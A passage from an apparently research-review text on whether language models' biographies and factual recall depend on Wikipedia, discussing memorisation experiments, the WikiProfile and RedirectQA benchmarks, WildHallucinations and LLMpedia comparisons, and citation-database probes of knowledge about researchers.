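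For a biography score, repeating a Wikipedia error is better evidence that a model relied on Wikipedia than repeating one of its sentences. If a model gives Marta Ellingsen's year of birth as 1931, the wrong year in her Wikipedia article, it probably got the year from that article or from something derived from it, however it phrases the claim.

### Matching wording without copying from Wikipedia

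Several things other than copying can cause high overlap. One is that stating a fact often requires using a name. The phrase "the University of Bergen", with the space before it, is 25 characters long, so almost any sentence that says where Marta Ellingsen taught will produce a match. Biographies also open in much the same way, with a name, dates, a nationality and an occupation.

Formulaic wording also recurs within Wikipedia. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) examined Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 models had completed exactly or almost exactly. Several were standard text. One template appeared on about 80 pages about provincial boards, and another on all 19 pages about Norway's parliamentary constituencies. A model could learn such a passage without training on the page the evaluator took it from. Another passage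 contained a *Guardian* quotation about Batman that also appeared on the newspaper's website.

Evaluators can allow for some of this with a baseline, as the recent studies of stories and research papers do. For biographies, the calculation could be:

excess overlap = overlap with the person's own article − overlap with the article on a similar person

If a model's biography of Marta Ellingsen overlapped 20% with her Wikipedia article and 15% with the article on another Norwegian botanist, only five percentage points of the overlap would be specific to her. Some of those five would come from names and titles that any account of her life must include. No large published study appears to have made this comparison for model-written biographies.

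Models can pass a completion test on text whose exact copies researchers had deleted from the training data, even though a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters succeeded on 151,598 of these 50-token sequences.

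Liu and colleagues deleted all exact copies of the sequences a model had completed, then trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text. The new model still completed about 40% of the sequences. When they instead deleted every stretch of training text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the retrained model completed about 1%.

When the researchers looked up sequences that models still reproduced after the first deletion, they always found near-duplicates in the training text that differed just enough to escape the search. After the stricter deletion, the remaining sequences were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model inventing a distinctive passage that happened to match.

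Liu and colleagues also tried to induce the effect deliberately. They took texts too recent to be in the models' training data, created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each and trained existing models on those copies. In one version they replaced half the tokens with random ones, so that no copy contained a long stretch of the original. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then complete the original word for word. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated this work while training a version of OLMo 2 from scratch. Their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences exactly, without ever having processed them in that form. They had replaced about 1.1 billion of its 210 billion training tokens for this test, so the percentage is not comparable with the 40% that survived deletion.

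An exact completion of a distinctive Wikipedia passage is strong evidence that the model's training text contained something very close to it. That text may not have come from Wikipedia itself, since a developer who removed Wikipedia but left in copies from other websites could still end up with a model that reproduces many of the same sentences.

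## Asking for the same fact in other words

Some of the models trained on invented people could recite a biography but not answer questions about it. Researchers can look for the same weakness in finished models, whose training text is usually secret, by changing the question while keeping the fact the same.

### How WikiProfile tests a fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this purpose, WikiProfile. It contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten tasks per fact. Every fact links two things, such as a band and its bassist. A direct question asks for the one the article mentions second, and a reverse question asks for the one it mentions first.

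One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. The table shows six of the ten tasks for this fact.

| Task | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article's text, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same passage, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
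| Direct question | A question about the bassist in words close to Wikipedia's, without the passage | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question, natural wording | The same question, but with "the three guys from Friends Again" | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question | A question about the band that Paterson helped form, in words close to Wikipedia's | Love and Money |
| Reverse question, natural wording | The same question in everyday words | Love and Money |

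The other four tasks are multiple-choice versions of the last four questions. The wrong options are plausible, such as James Grant, the band's singer.

Each model attempts every task eight times, and a second model grades the answers:

grade = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Vague or evasive answers don't count. A model passes a task if its grade is above 0.5. It has *encoded* the fact if it passes at least one of the two tasks that include the passage, and it *knows* the fact if it passes all four questions without the passage. If a model has encoded a fact but does not know it, that counts as a failure of recall.

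Calderon and colleagues measured knowledge with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate text before it answers. They always measured encoding without it, because a model that reasons might work out an answer it had never stored.

### Stored but not recalled

The leading models could complete nearly all the passages but often failed at least one of the questions. The table covers eight of the 13 models.

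| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning | Encoded, but not known without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 73.2% | 86.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% | 40.2% |
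| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 13.5% |

Calderon and colleagues single out Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning. (Their introduction gives 25% to 33%, but the detailed figures support the higher range.) Larger Gemma models had encoded far more facts than smaller ones. GPT-5.2, though newer, did worse than GPT-5 on every measure in the table.

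The researchers conclude that the main obstacle to factual accuracy in the best models is now recall, not storage. But part of the gap between the facts a model has encoded and the facts it knows comes from their definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would count as knowing only 66% of the facts.

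The direct questions are the most relevant to a biography, which starts from a name and supplies the details. Of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions on 82.9%, both reverse questions on 74%, and all four on about 65%. Judged by the direct questions alone, it failed to recall about 17% of its encoded facts, about half the 35% failure rate when recall requires passing all four.

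Even 65% is far above the 9.7% that Allen-Zhu and Li's model achieved after training on one fixed biography per person. The comparison is rough because the facts and models are so different, but GPT-5 clearly does much more than repeat memorized text.

### Rewording the question

If models depended on Wikipedia's wording, they should do better on questions that reuse it. Calderon and colleagues compared the two wordings of each question for all 13 models, with and without reasoning, in both directions and in both the open and the multiple-choice format. None of the 104 statistical tests showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

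This is good evidence against a strong dependence on the exact phrasing of the question, but it doesn't rule out a weak one. With about 2,150 facts and a strict correction, the test could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. The natural versions also keep the names and most of the other identifying details, so a model that relied on those would do equally well on both.

The tests compare overall success rates, which can stay the same while the answers to individual questions change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested for such changes by having GPT-4.1-mini rephrase questions from four datasets, including SimpleQA, and keeping only the versions that passed two automatic checks for identical meaning. Across 13 models, average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points. But in the worst case, the grade for the original wording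 differed from the most common grade among the variants on 23% of the questions.

Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and an abstention. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's grade changed on 21.8% of the questions, but it answered only 9.1% correctly in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote, so at least a quarter of the changes must have been of this kind.

The changes also went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. That looks more like uncertainty than dependence on a particular wording, since a model that is almost evenly split between two answers can switch after any small change to the prompt. Faghih and colleagues took one answer per wording, whereas WikiProfile takes eight, which makes its result for each fact more stable.

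The passage makes a larger difference than the phrasing of the question. GPT-5 passed at least one passage task for 95% of the facts, but passed both direct questions for only about 79%. It may need Wikipedia's sentences to retrieve some facts, or it may be helped by related information in the passage. The passage about Love and Money, for example, gives the band's home city, the year it formed and the names of its other members, any of which might help a model retrieve the bassist's name.

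WikiProfile cannot separate the two explanations because it always uses the article's own text. An evaluator could separate them by giving the model the same information in new sentences. If the model still named Paterson, it would not need Wikipedia's wording to answer correctly.

### Reverse questions and rare subjects

Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, a pattern called the reversal curse. A model might correctly give 1964 as the year Marta Ellingsen began teaching at the University of Bergen, yet be unable to name the Norwegian botanist who began teaching there that year. A biography score would not reveal this problem, because the prompt always supplies the name.

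Reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones in the multiple-choice versions. They were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had stored the link in both directions but could not always retrieve it in reverse.

A simpler explanation is that once "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can check whether that band's bassist was Bobby Paterson, which amounts to answering the direct question. It can therefore recognize the right option without a link from Paterson to the band.

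An article's popularity matters even more than the question's direction. Calderon and colleagues compared the 20% of facts from the most viewed pages with the 20% from the least viewed. The figures are for Gemini 3 Pro, and the last two rows count only facts that the model had encoded.

| | Popular pages | Rare pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Known without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points |
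| Known with reasoning added | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

Many researchers had thought that models made errors about obscure subjects because they had never stored the facts. For the leading models, most of the difference between obscure and well-known subjects now seems to lie in recall. The smaller Gemma models still showed large differences in encoding.

The pattern fits the experiments with invented people, in which varied wording improved recall much more than it improved encoding. Popular subjects probably have many differently worded descriptions in the training text, and rare subjects probably have few. But page views are only a proxy for how often a fact occurs in that text, and the study did not measure how varied the descriptions were. All the rare subjects have Wikipedia pages, so the comparison leaves out people without one.

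A model may have stored an obscure person's article and still get details wrong in their biography, so a low FActScore on such people is weak evidence that the model lacks the facts.

### What reasoning recovers

When models trained to reason were allowed to do so, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not otherwise know, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two.

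In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why reasoning helps Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts, even when the facts require no working out. One is the extra computation. When they replaced the model's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a checked subset of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without any reasoning to 26.2%. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple template questions, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

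The other cause is that the model recalls related facts as it reasons, and these help it find the answer. The researchers extracted a short list of such facts, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the list to the model with reasoning turned off. Most of the benefit remained. So a model that reasons seems to write a substitute for the missing passage in its own words. This supports the view that the passage is useful for its related information and not just for Wikipedia's phrasing.

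The method carries a risk because some of the facts a model recalls are invented. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the statements in the reasoning and found that answers were substantially more likely to be wrong when the reasoning contained a false one.

A different kind of hint also brings out stored facts. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. In English, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of at least two tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy.

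The hint gives away part of the answer, so some of these corrections may be guesses. If someone asks where Marta Ellingsen taught and supplies "Ber", few Norwegian universities fit. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that began the same type of answer and that the model had rated equally likely. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests they had stored at least something about the answer.

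Turning on reasoning might therefore raise a model's biography score without adding to its stored knowledge. Scores can be compared as measures of stored knowledge only if the models had the same opportunity to reason.

### Changing the name

The WikiProfile questions change the sentence around the name but mostly keep the name itself. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) changes the name instead. Its dataset, RedirectQA, takes alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types one of them to the right article. Each question keeps the same fact and answer but replaces the title of the subject's article with another name for the subject.

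The dataset covers 14,672 facts about people and other subjects, and 15,888 pairs of names. These examples are from Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023.

| Name in the question | Question | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Guetta | Occupation | DJ | Right |
| Jack Back (a pseudonym of Guetta's) | Occupation | Actor | Wrong |
| José García Castro | Sport | Baseball | Wrong |
| Pepillo II (the same player) | Sport | Soccer | Right |
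| J. M. Coetzee | City of birth | Cape Town | Right |
| J M Coetzee | City of birth | Cape Town | Right |

Across the 13 models tested, small differences in spelling, punctuation or accents rarely changed whether the answer was right. Alternative names and abbreviations did so much more often, and initials were especially difficult. Misspellings and other common errors were in between. Larger models were often more consistent. Nishida and colleagues found much the same pattern when they repeated the test with a second wording of every question.

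In a preliminary test on an existing dataset, Pythia-12B answered only one question correctly in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs, where one question used the article's title and the other used another name for the same subject. The published counts imply that it answered 7,106 questions correctly under the title but failed 2,821 of them, or 40%, under the other name. In 608 pairs, it was right only under the other name.

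The model may fail because it linked the fact to only one name, or because it may not have learned that the two names belong to the same person. Many people who know that David Guetta is a DJ would not recognize "Jack Back" either. When the researchers asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names referred to the same thing, its balanced accuracy was 52%, barely better than chance. But missing knowledge of the names cannot fully explain the pattern, because the model was no better at matching initials than long names, although initials caused more failures in the main test.

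Nishida and colleagues also counted names in the training text of models whose training text is public. For questions that used the article's title, accuracy rose with the number of times the subject appeared under any name. Once they controlled for that total, the frequency of the title itself made little or no difference. Models therefore seem to at least partly combine what they learn about a person under different names. The correlations are weak, with none above 0.25, and other differences between famous and obscure subjects could contribute to them.

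Most of the models in RedirectQA are small or old, and the only commercial one is GPT-4o-mini. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) provides some evidence on a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model recognized 92.7% of a sample of public figures, and for those it recognized, the occupation it gave matched Wikidata 92.6% of the time. It also matched 66% of slightly altered names to the intended person, while claiming to know only about 5% of made-up names. It failed to match the other third of the altered names, although declining to match a name that is not quite right can be sensible.

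FActScore requests each biography under a single name, so it tests what a model can retrieve from that name. An evaluator could request a second biography under a birth name or pseudonym and compare the claims in the two.

### Other sources, guesses and biographies

None of these tests shows that a model learned a fact from Wikipedia. To build WikiProfile, the researchers had a model with Google Search answer each question, and they discarded the fact if the answer was ambiguous or offered several possibilities. Most of the remaining facts therefore probably appear on other websites too, but the researchers did not measure how many do, and the search could have returned Wikipedia itself. Models may answer some reworded questions correctly because they were trained on other pages that describe the same facts differently. A fact that appears in only one Wikipedia article could be much harder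 to recall.

The encoding figures may also include informed guesses. The researchers tried to prevent this by having a model reject passages that gave the answer away, such as one that gives a strait's name in Persian before saying that the strait is next to Iran. Only 36% of the candidate facts passed this and two related checks. The smallest Gemma model had encoded 14% of the final set, so the answers are not easy to guess. But larger models are better at guessing as well as at storing facts, and about 100 words of context can rule out many possible answers.

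Unlike Hubble, WikiProfile has no comparison models trained without the facts, which would show how many answers are guesses. An evaluator could estimate this by testing a model on passages about events after its training ended, then subtracting its success rate on those from its rate on the other passages. If some facts counted as encoded were guesses, some apparent recall failures would be facts the model had never stored.

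Another useful comparison would be with facts missing from Wikipedia, such as some of those in a national biography. If a model answered questions about these facts as well as it answers WikiProfile's, its knowledge would extend well beyond Wikipedia. If it did much worse even though the people were equally prominent, that would suggest it relies particularly on Wikipedia. WikiProfile cannot distinguish these cases because it takes all its facts from Wikipedia.

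Its questions also differ from what a biography requires. People are one of nine subject categories. Each fact has at least 30 words of the article before it, which excludes the date of birth that usually comes right after a person's name. A short question also requires one particular fact, while a model writing a biography can select its facts and leave out those it has low confidence in.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) connects the two kinds of test by asking a model each factual question both separately and as part of a longer request, then checking whether the answers are both right or both wrong. If this method is applied to biographies, a model that mostly recites should state some facts correctly in the biography that it cannot give when asked separately, while a model that knows the facts but makes mistakes in longer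 answers should do the opposite.

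## People and subjects with and without a Wikipedia page

If models mostly reproduce Wikipedia, they should do worse on people who have no article there than on equally well-documented people who have one. The best-known results on obscure people cannot be used to test this. For example, ChatGPT's FActScore fell from about 80% to 16% as people became rarer, but all of those people had Wikipedia pages. Min and colleagues counted a person as "very rare" if Wikipedia mentioned them fewer than 100 times and their page had fewer than 100 views.

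The score of the search service PerplexityAI also fell by about half as the people became more obscure. It could have found an article on each of them, so a lack of stored knowledge cannot be the only reason. An obscure person's article is often short and supports few claims, and an obscure name is easier to confuse with another. Min and colleagues print one answer to a request for a biography of John Estes that instead describes the actor William Estes.

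Newer biography tests often have the same limitation. *HalluVerse25* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, also takes its people from Wikidata and Wikipedia, and acknowledges that these sites are unlikely to represent the world's population accurately.

### Subjects from real conversations

In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared subjects with and without Wikipedia pages. They took names from a collection of one million conversations between users and chatbots, and had GPT-4o remove names with more than one meaning. About 7,900 subjects remained, including people, companies, games and software. For each subject, they collected the top ten Google results and kept the usable pages, about six on average. For 52% of the subjects, these pages did not include a Wikipedia article.

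They then asked 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, for a paragraph on each subject, and checked the claims against the collected pages with the FActScore procedure. Besides the usual average, they calculated a strict score:

strict score = answers in which the pages support every claim ÷ all subjects, including those on which the model abstained

An answer fails the strict test if it contains even one unsupported claim. On 5,891 subjects that five leading models all answered, the pages supported 95.1% of GPT-4o's claims, but only 39.7% of its answers passed.

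Zhao and colleagues compared eight models' strict scores on subjects with and without a Wikipedia page. All eight scored lower on subjects without a page, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o dropped the most. Heavy reliance on Wikipedia would produce this result, but so would several other differences between the two groups of subjects.

### Other explanations for the lower scores

Abstention is one possible cause of the drops, because the strict score counts it as failure. Claude 3 Haiku abstained on 27% of all subjects, so abstentions alone could lower its strict score. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which had the largest drops, abstained on only about 3% and 5% of subjects. Even if all of GPT-4o's abstentions were on subjects without a page, it would have abstained on only about 9% of that group. Abstention is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the largest drops.

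Fame is harder to rule out, because it makes people more likely to be described both on Wikipedia and on other websites. Subjects without a page are therefore probably rarer in training text generally. Zhao and colleagues estimated rarity from the probability Llama-3-8B assigned to each name, and models without search did much worse on the least probable names. They reported this result separately from the comparison by Wikipedia presence, so their results don't separate the effect of fame from the effect of having a page. Name probability is also a crude measure of rarity, since an unknown person can have a common name.

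The evidence may also be thinner for subjects without a page, because the evidence for the other group includes the Wikipedia article, which consists mostly of checkable statements. Zhao and colleagues examined the rejected claims about 50 subjects by hand and found that 19% to 27% of the claims, depending on the model, had been wrongly rejected because the verifier failed to retrieve the right passage or misjudged it. They concluded that these errors affected the models about equally, but did not report whether they affected both groups of subjects equally.

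A small difference here would matter a great deal. The pages failed to support 7.7% of GPT-4o's claims, and if 19% of those were not mistakes, the procedure wrongly rejected about 1.5% of all its claims. Suppose the rate were 1% for subjects with pages and 2% for subjects without. A model that made no mistakes at all would then get these strict scores for answers of 27 claims, about GPT-4o's average:

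With a page: 0.99²⁷ ≈ 76%

Without a page: 0.98²⁷ ≈ 58%

The two rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that wrong rejections occur independently. But it shows that the strict score could produce an 18-point gap between the groups even if the model were equally accurate about both.

The groups may also contain different kinds of subject. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Wikipedia covered science and history best, and newer or more specialized subjects less well. Models also do worse on some kinds of subject than others, and people are among the hardest. The table gives the usual score, which ignores abstentions.

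| Model | Subjects answered | Supported claims, all subjects | Supported claims, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.6% | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.2% | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 92.3% | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.9% | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.1% | 87.0% | 81.5% |
| Command R+, with search | 97.2% | 85.6% | 78.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.1% | 75.1% | 58.9% |

Most of these models did worse on people than on subjects in general, by as much as 16 points for Mistral-7B. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, which abstained most. The published comparison of subjects with and without a Wikipedia page combines all kinds of subject, so it does not show how large the drop was for people alone.

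Command R and Command R+ search the web as they answer, and they too did worse on subjects without a page. Training overlap alone cannot explain this, because the search supplies text about the subject. Rarity doesn't explain it well either, because models with search held up better than the others on rare names. One possible explanation is that, for subjects with a page, the search returned the Wikipedia article, so a model could copy claims from the same text that the verifier would later consult.

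Sonar-Large, another model with search, had a higher strict score with search turned off. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 unsupported claims by the two Command models. In 44% of cases, the model had the right text but did not follow it. Another 28% were evaluation errors, and only 4% came from irrelevant search results. Contradictions between websites accounted for 18%. For example, different pages gave Dongmei Zhang's position at Microsoft Research Asia as assistant managing director and as deputy managing director.

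WildHallucinations is therefore good evidence that chatbots in 2024 gave less reliable answers about subjects without a Wikipedia page, but only weak evidence that the missing page was the cause.

### LLMpedia on and off Wikipedia

LLMpedia allows a better comparison because Saeed and Razniewski checked both groups of subjects against the same websites. GPT-5-mini wrote an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the subjects it had linked to, and repeated this until there were about a million. Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 of these articles at random. Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects but not the other 433.

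As in the comparison with Grokipedia, they checked claims from each article against the subject's Wikipedia page, if there was one. They also checked claims against up to three pages from 133 selected websites, including those of academic publishers, governments and news agencies. The second check excluded Wikipedia and its copies, and left out subjects with no usable page on those websites.

Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims about subjects it covers, while the other sites supported 57.6% of the claims about subjects it does not cover. Because the two figures rest on different evidence, the gap of almost 11 points does not by itself show an advantage for subjects on Wikipedia. Across the whole sample, the other sites supported 56.5% of the claims.

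Saeed and Razniewski do not report how the subjects with Wikipedia pages scored on the other sites, but their published averages imply a figure, because they give every article equal weight. The other sites had evidence on 779 subjects, of which 311 were absent from Wikipedia and 468 were on it:

(779 × 56.5% − 311 × 57.6%) ÷ 468 ≈ 55.8%

The last row of the table contains results of this calculation, not published figures.

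| Subjects | Evidence | Articles | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 567 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Whole sample | Other sites | 779 | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
| Not on Wikipedia | Other sites | 311 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |
| On Wikipedia (calculated) | Other sites | 468 | 55.8% | 0.8% | 43.5% |

When both groups are checked against the same kind of evidence, subjects with a Wikipedia page score about two points lower than those without one, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. So most of the apparent gap, and perhaps all of it, comes from the change of evidence. The same change lowered the score even for LLMpedia's articles on Wikipedia's most-edited subjects, from 86.0% to 76.3%.

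Other evidence can shift the score in the opposite direction. Amatya and colleagues searched the open web and found that Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the biography claims that the web supported.

Missing evidence could still hide a real difference between the groups. The other sites had nothing usable on 28% of the subjects absent from Wikipedia, compared with 17% of the subjects on it. If every article without evidence counted as entirely unsupported, the scores would be about 41% for subjects absent from Wikipedia and 46% for subjects on it. That assumption is harsh, but the result does depend on how articles without evidence are scored.

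### Scores by distance from the starting article

Saeed and Razniewski also grouped articles by the number of links between them and the Vannevar Bush article. The scores below cover only subjects with Wikipedia pages, and all of them use Wikipedia as the evidence.

| Links from the start | Share of subjects on Wikipedia | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
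| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The first row covers only ten articles, but the later rows cover over 100 each and follow the same trend. The share of supported claims falls steadily, the share of unverifiable claims rises by about as much, and contradicted claims stay rare.

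Subjects further from the start are probably more obscure, so this resembles the fall in FActScore. All of these subjects have Wikipedia pages, so the cause can't be a missing article, but it could be a short one. If GPT-5-mini's article contains ten checkable claims and Wikipedia has only three sentences on the subject, many of the claims will lack support even if they are true.

Saeed and Razniewski found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. All three models started from Vannevar Bush, and the comparison was between subjects that all three had reached and random subjects from each model's own collection. Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims about the shared subjects but 78.6% of those about the random ones. For Llama, support fell from 79.1% to 64.5%. Excluding unverifiable claims, no model's precision fell by more than 1.1 points.

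### Knowledge or plausible invention

In March 2026, Saeed and Razniewski interpreted the unverifiable claims as true knowledge that the evidence did not cover. They called the difference between LLMpedia's score and GPT-5-mini's results on standard tests "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". They argued mainly that contradictions stayed below about 2% at every distance, so the model did not seem to be making more false statements about obscure subjects.

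The low contradiction rate is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a source contradicts a false claim only if it covers the same point. If a model invented a doctoral student for Marta Ellingsen, hardly any page would say she had no such student, so the claim would be unverifiable rather than contradicted. Invented claims and true but poorly documented claims both increase the unverifiable share. For subjects without a Wikipedia page, the share of true claims could therefore be between about 58% and 99%, assuming the verifier made no mistakes.

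By September 2026, Saeed and Razniewski had become more cautious. The abstract of their follow-up paper calls unverifiable claims "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell", although a later passage still repeats the older interpretation. They also warn that some LLMpedia subjects may not exist. An invented subject would usually have no usable web page, so it would be left out of the score instead of lowering it.

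In a small check, Min and colleagues found web support for only three of 30 rejected claims about rare people, which suggests that most of ChatGPT's unsupported claims in 2023 were made up. In an example from LLMpedia, by contrast, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and other websites supported five of the remaining six. A professional association with its own archive has a larger web presence than most obscure people, so neither case shows what to expect for a typical subject.

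Older models could invent details about subjects that do not exist. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) replaced the subjects of ordinary list questions with made-up names, such as by asking for 25 manga drawn by the nonexistent Haru Tanemura. Pythia models never abstained. Models with fewer than one billion parameters mostly repeated themselves, and about 15% of their answers were new inventions. In larger models, the share was over 30%. These models had not been trained to answer questions or abstain, and newer ones can be more careful, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 was with made-up names. But a model that recognizes an unfamiliar name can still invent a detail about a real person.

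Asking a model the same question several times is a partial test that needs no outside source, since the model may repeat what it has stored and vary what it invents. Min and colleagues tried a verifier that checks each claim against other answers from the same model. They measured it by F1, which combines the share of unsupported claims that the verifier flags with the share of flagged claims that are unsupported. On ChatGPT's biographies, it scored 48.4, compared with 61.9 for the same verifying model with Wikipedia passages. Consistency can help sort unverifiable claims, but a model can also repeat the same mistake.

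### Facts about people from citation databases

Academic databases can replace Wikipedia as the reference for testing a model's knowledge of people. They list the papers, coauthors and employers of millions of researchers, most of whom have no Wikipedia article.

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. The papers came from eight disciplines and ranged from uncited work to papers with more than 4,000 citations. The main error rate was:

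error rate = (wrong names + missing names) ÷ all different names in the two lists

If Ellingsen, Berg and Dahl wrote a paper and the model lists Ellingsen, Berg and Lund, the error rate is 50%, because two of the four distinct names are errors: Lund is wrong and Dahl is missing. Error rates exceeded 98% for rarely cited papers and fell below 37% for highly cited ones, and the general pattern was the same in every model and discipline.

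Zhong and colleagues also checked whether citations reflect how often a paper occurs in training text. In OLMo 2's training data, the title and first author of papers with fewer than five citations almost never occurred together, and the counts generally rose with citations. So accuracy also falls steeply with rarity when Wikipedia is not the reference. Models' successes on well-known papers also show that they have stored many facts about people that a biography would rarely include, although Wikipedia's footnotes cite some of these papers with their authors' names.

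The researchers interpret results from a multiple-choice version of the test as evidence that models had stored many authors they could not name. This interpretation fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that, in 10 of 13 models, rare facts lagged further behind common ones in recall than in encoding. It fits less well with the near-zero counts for rarely cited papers, though the search could miss titles that differed in capitalization or punctuation.

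Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 345 questions about computer scientists chosen from such databases by citation count. A correct answer had to name the researcher's field and something verifiable, such as a paper, coauthor or employer, so a plausible guess about the field was not enough. Li left out people whose names were too easily confused, and machine learning researchers, because training text might cover their work unusually well. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer for researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

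In less formal tests, Li found that two researchers with similar citation counts could get very different results. Models seemed to recognize researchers whose work had broad influence more reliably than those whose citations were spread over many minor papers. Li also warns that a model's refusal policy can lower its score by tens of percentage points, so a model that refuses to describe a little-known person does not always lack the knowledge to do so.

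The choice of reference database also affects the results. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) tested whether models gave more accurate coauthor lists for highly cited researchers than for others. Llama 4 Scout showed a significant difference in several disciplines, but which disciplines depended on whether the reference was OpenAlex or Google Scholar.

None of these studies compares researchers who have Wikipedia pages with equally cited researchers who do not, so they do not show how much a page adds to what models can recall about a person. They do show that models can recall facts about people from outside Wikipedia's biographies, and that this recall declines quickly as people become less prominent.

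### Rare facts about well-known people

Some facts about famous people are rare. Pan and colleagues built questions from disagreements between web pages, and the questions include some rare facts about people such as Mother Teresa, Frederick Douglass and Marilyn Monroe. Models were told to give every version they recalled if reputable sources disagreed. The 1,094 questions are based on 402 separate disagreements, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,094 unrelated questions would.

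| Model | Both versions | One version | Neither, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.1% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.2% | 38.0% | 56.8% |

The best models nearly always gave at least one version, but often not a rare one. For example, Mother Teresa's usual date of birth, 26 August, appears on many websites. Eighteen of the 32 models also gave 27 August, typically explaining that she was baptized that day and regarded it as her true birthday. None of the models gave both reported causes of death for the Pakistani politician Benazir Bhutto, a skull fracture and a gunshot wound to the neck.

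Pan and colleagues also estimated how the results varied with the number of documents supporting each version, holding the number for the other version constant. One standard deviation more documents for the less common version went with a 15-point rise in answers that gave both versions. The same increase for the dominant version went with a 10-point fall in complete failures, but also a 4-point fall in answers that gave both. More documents for the dominant version may therefore help a model answer at all while making it slightly less likely to mention the alternative. If the dominant version comes from Wikipedia, an evaluator who checks a biography against Wikipedia will not penalize it for omitting the other version.

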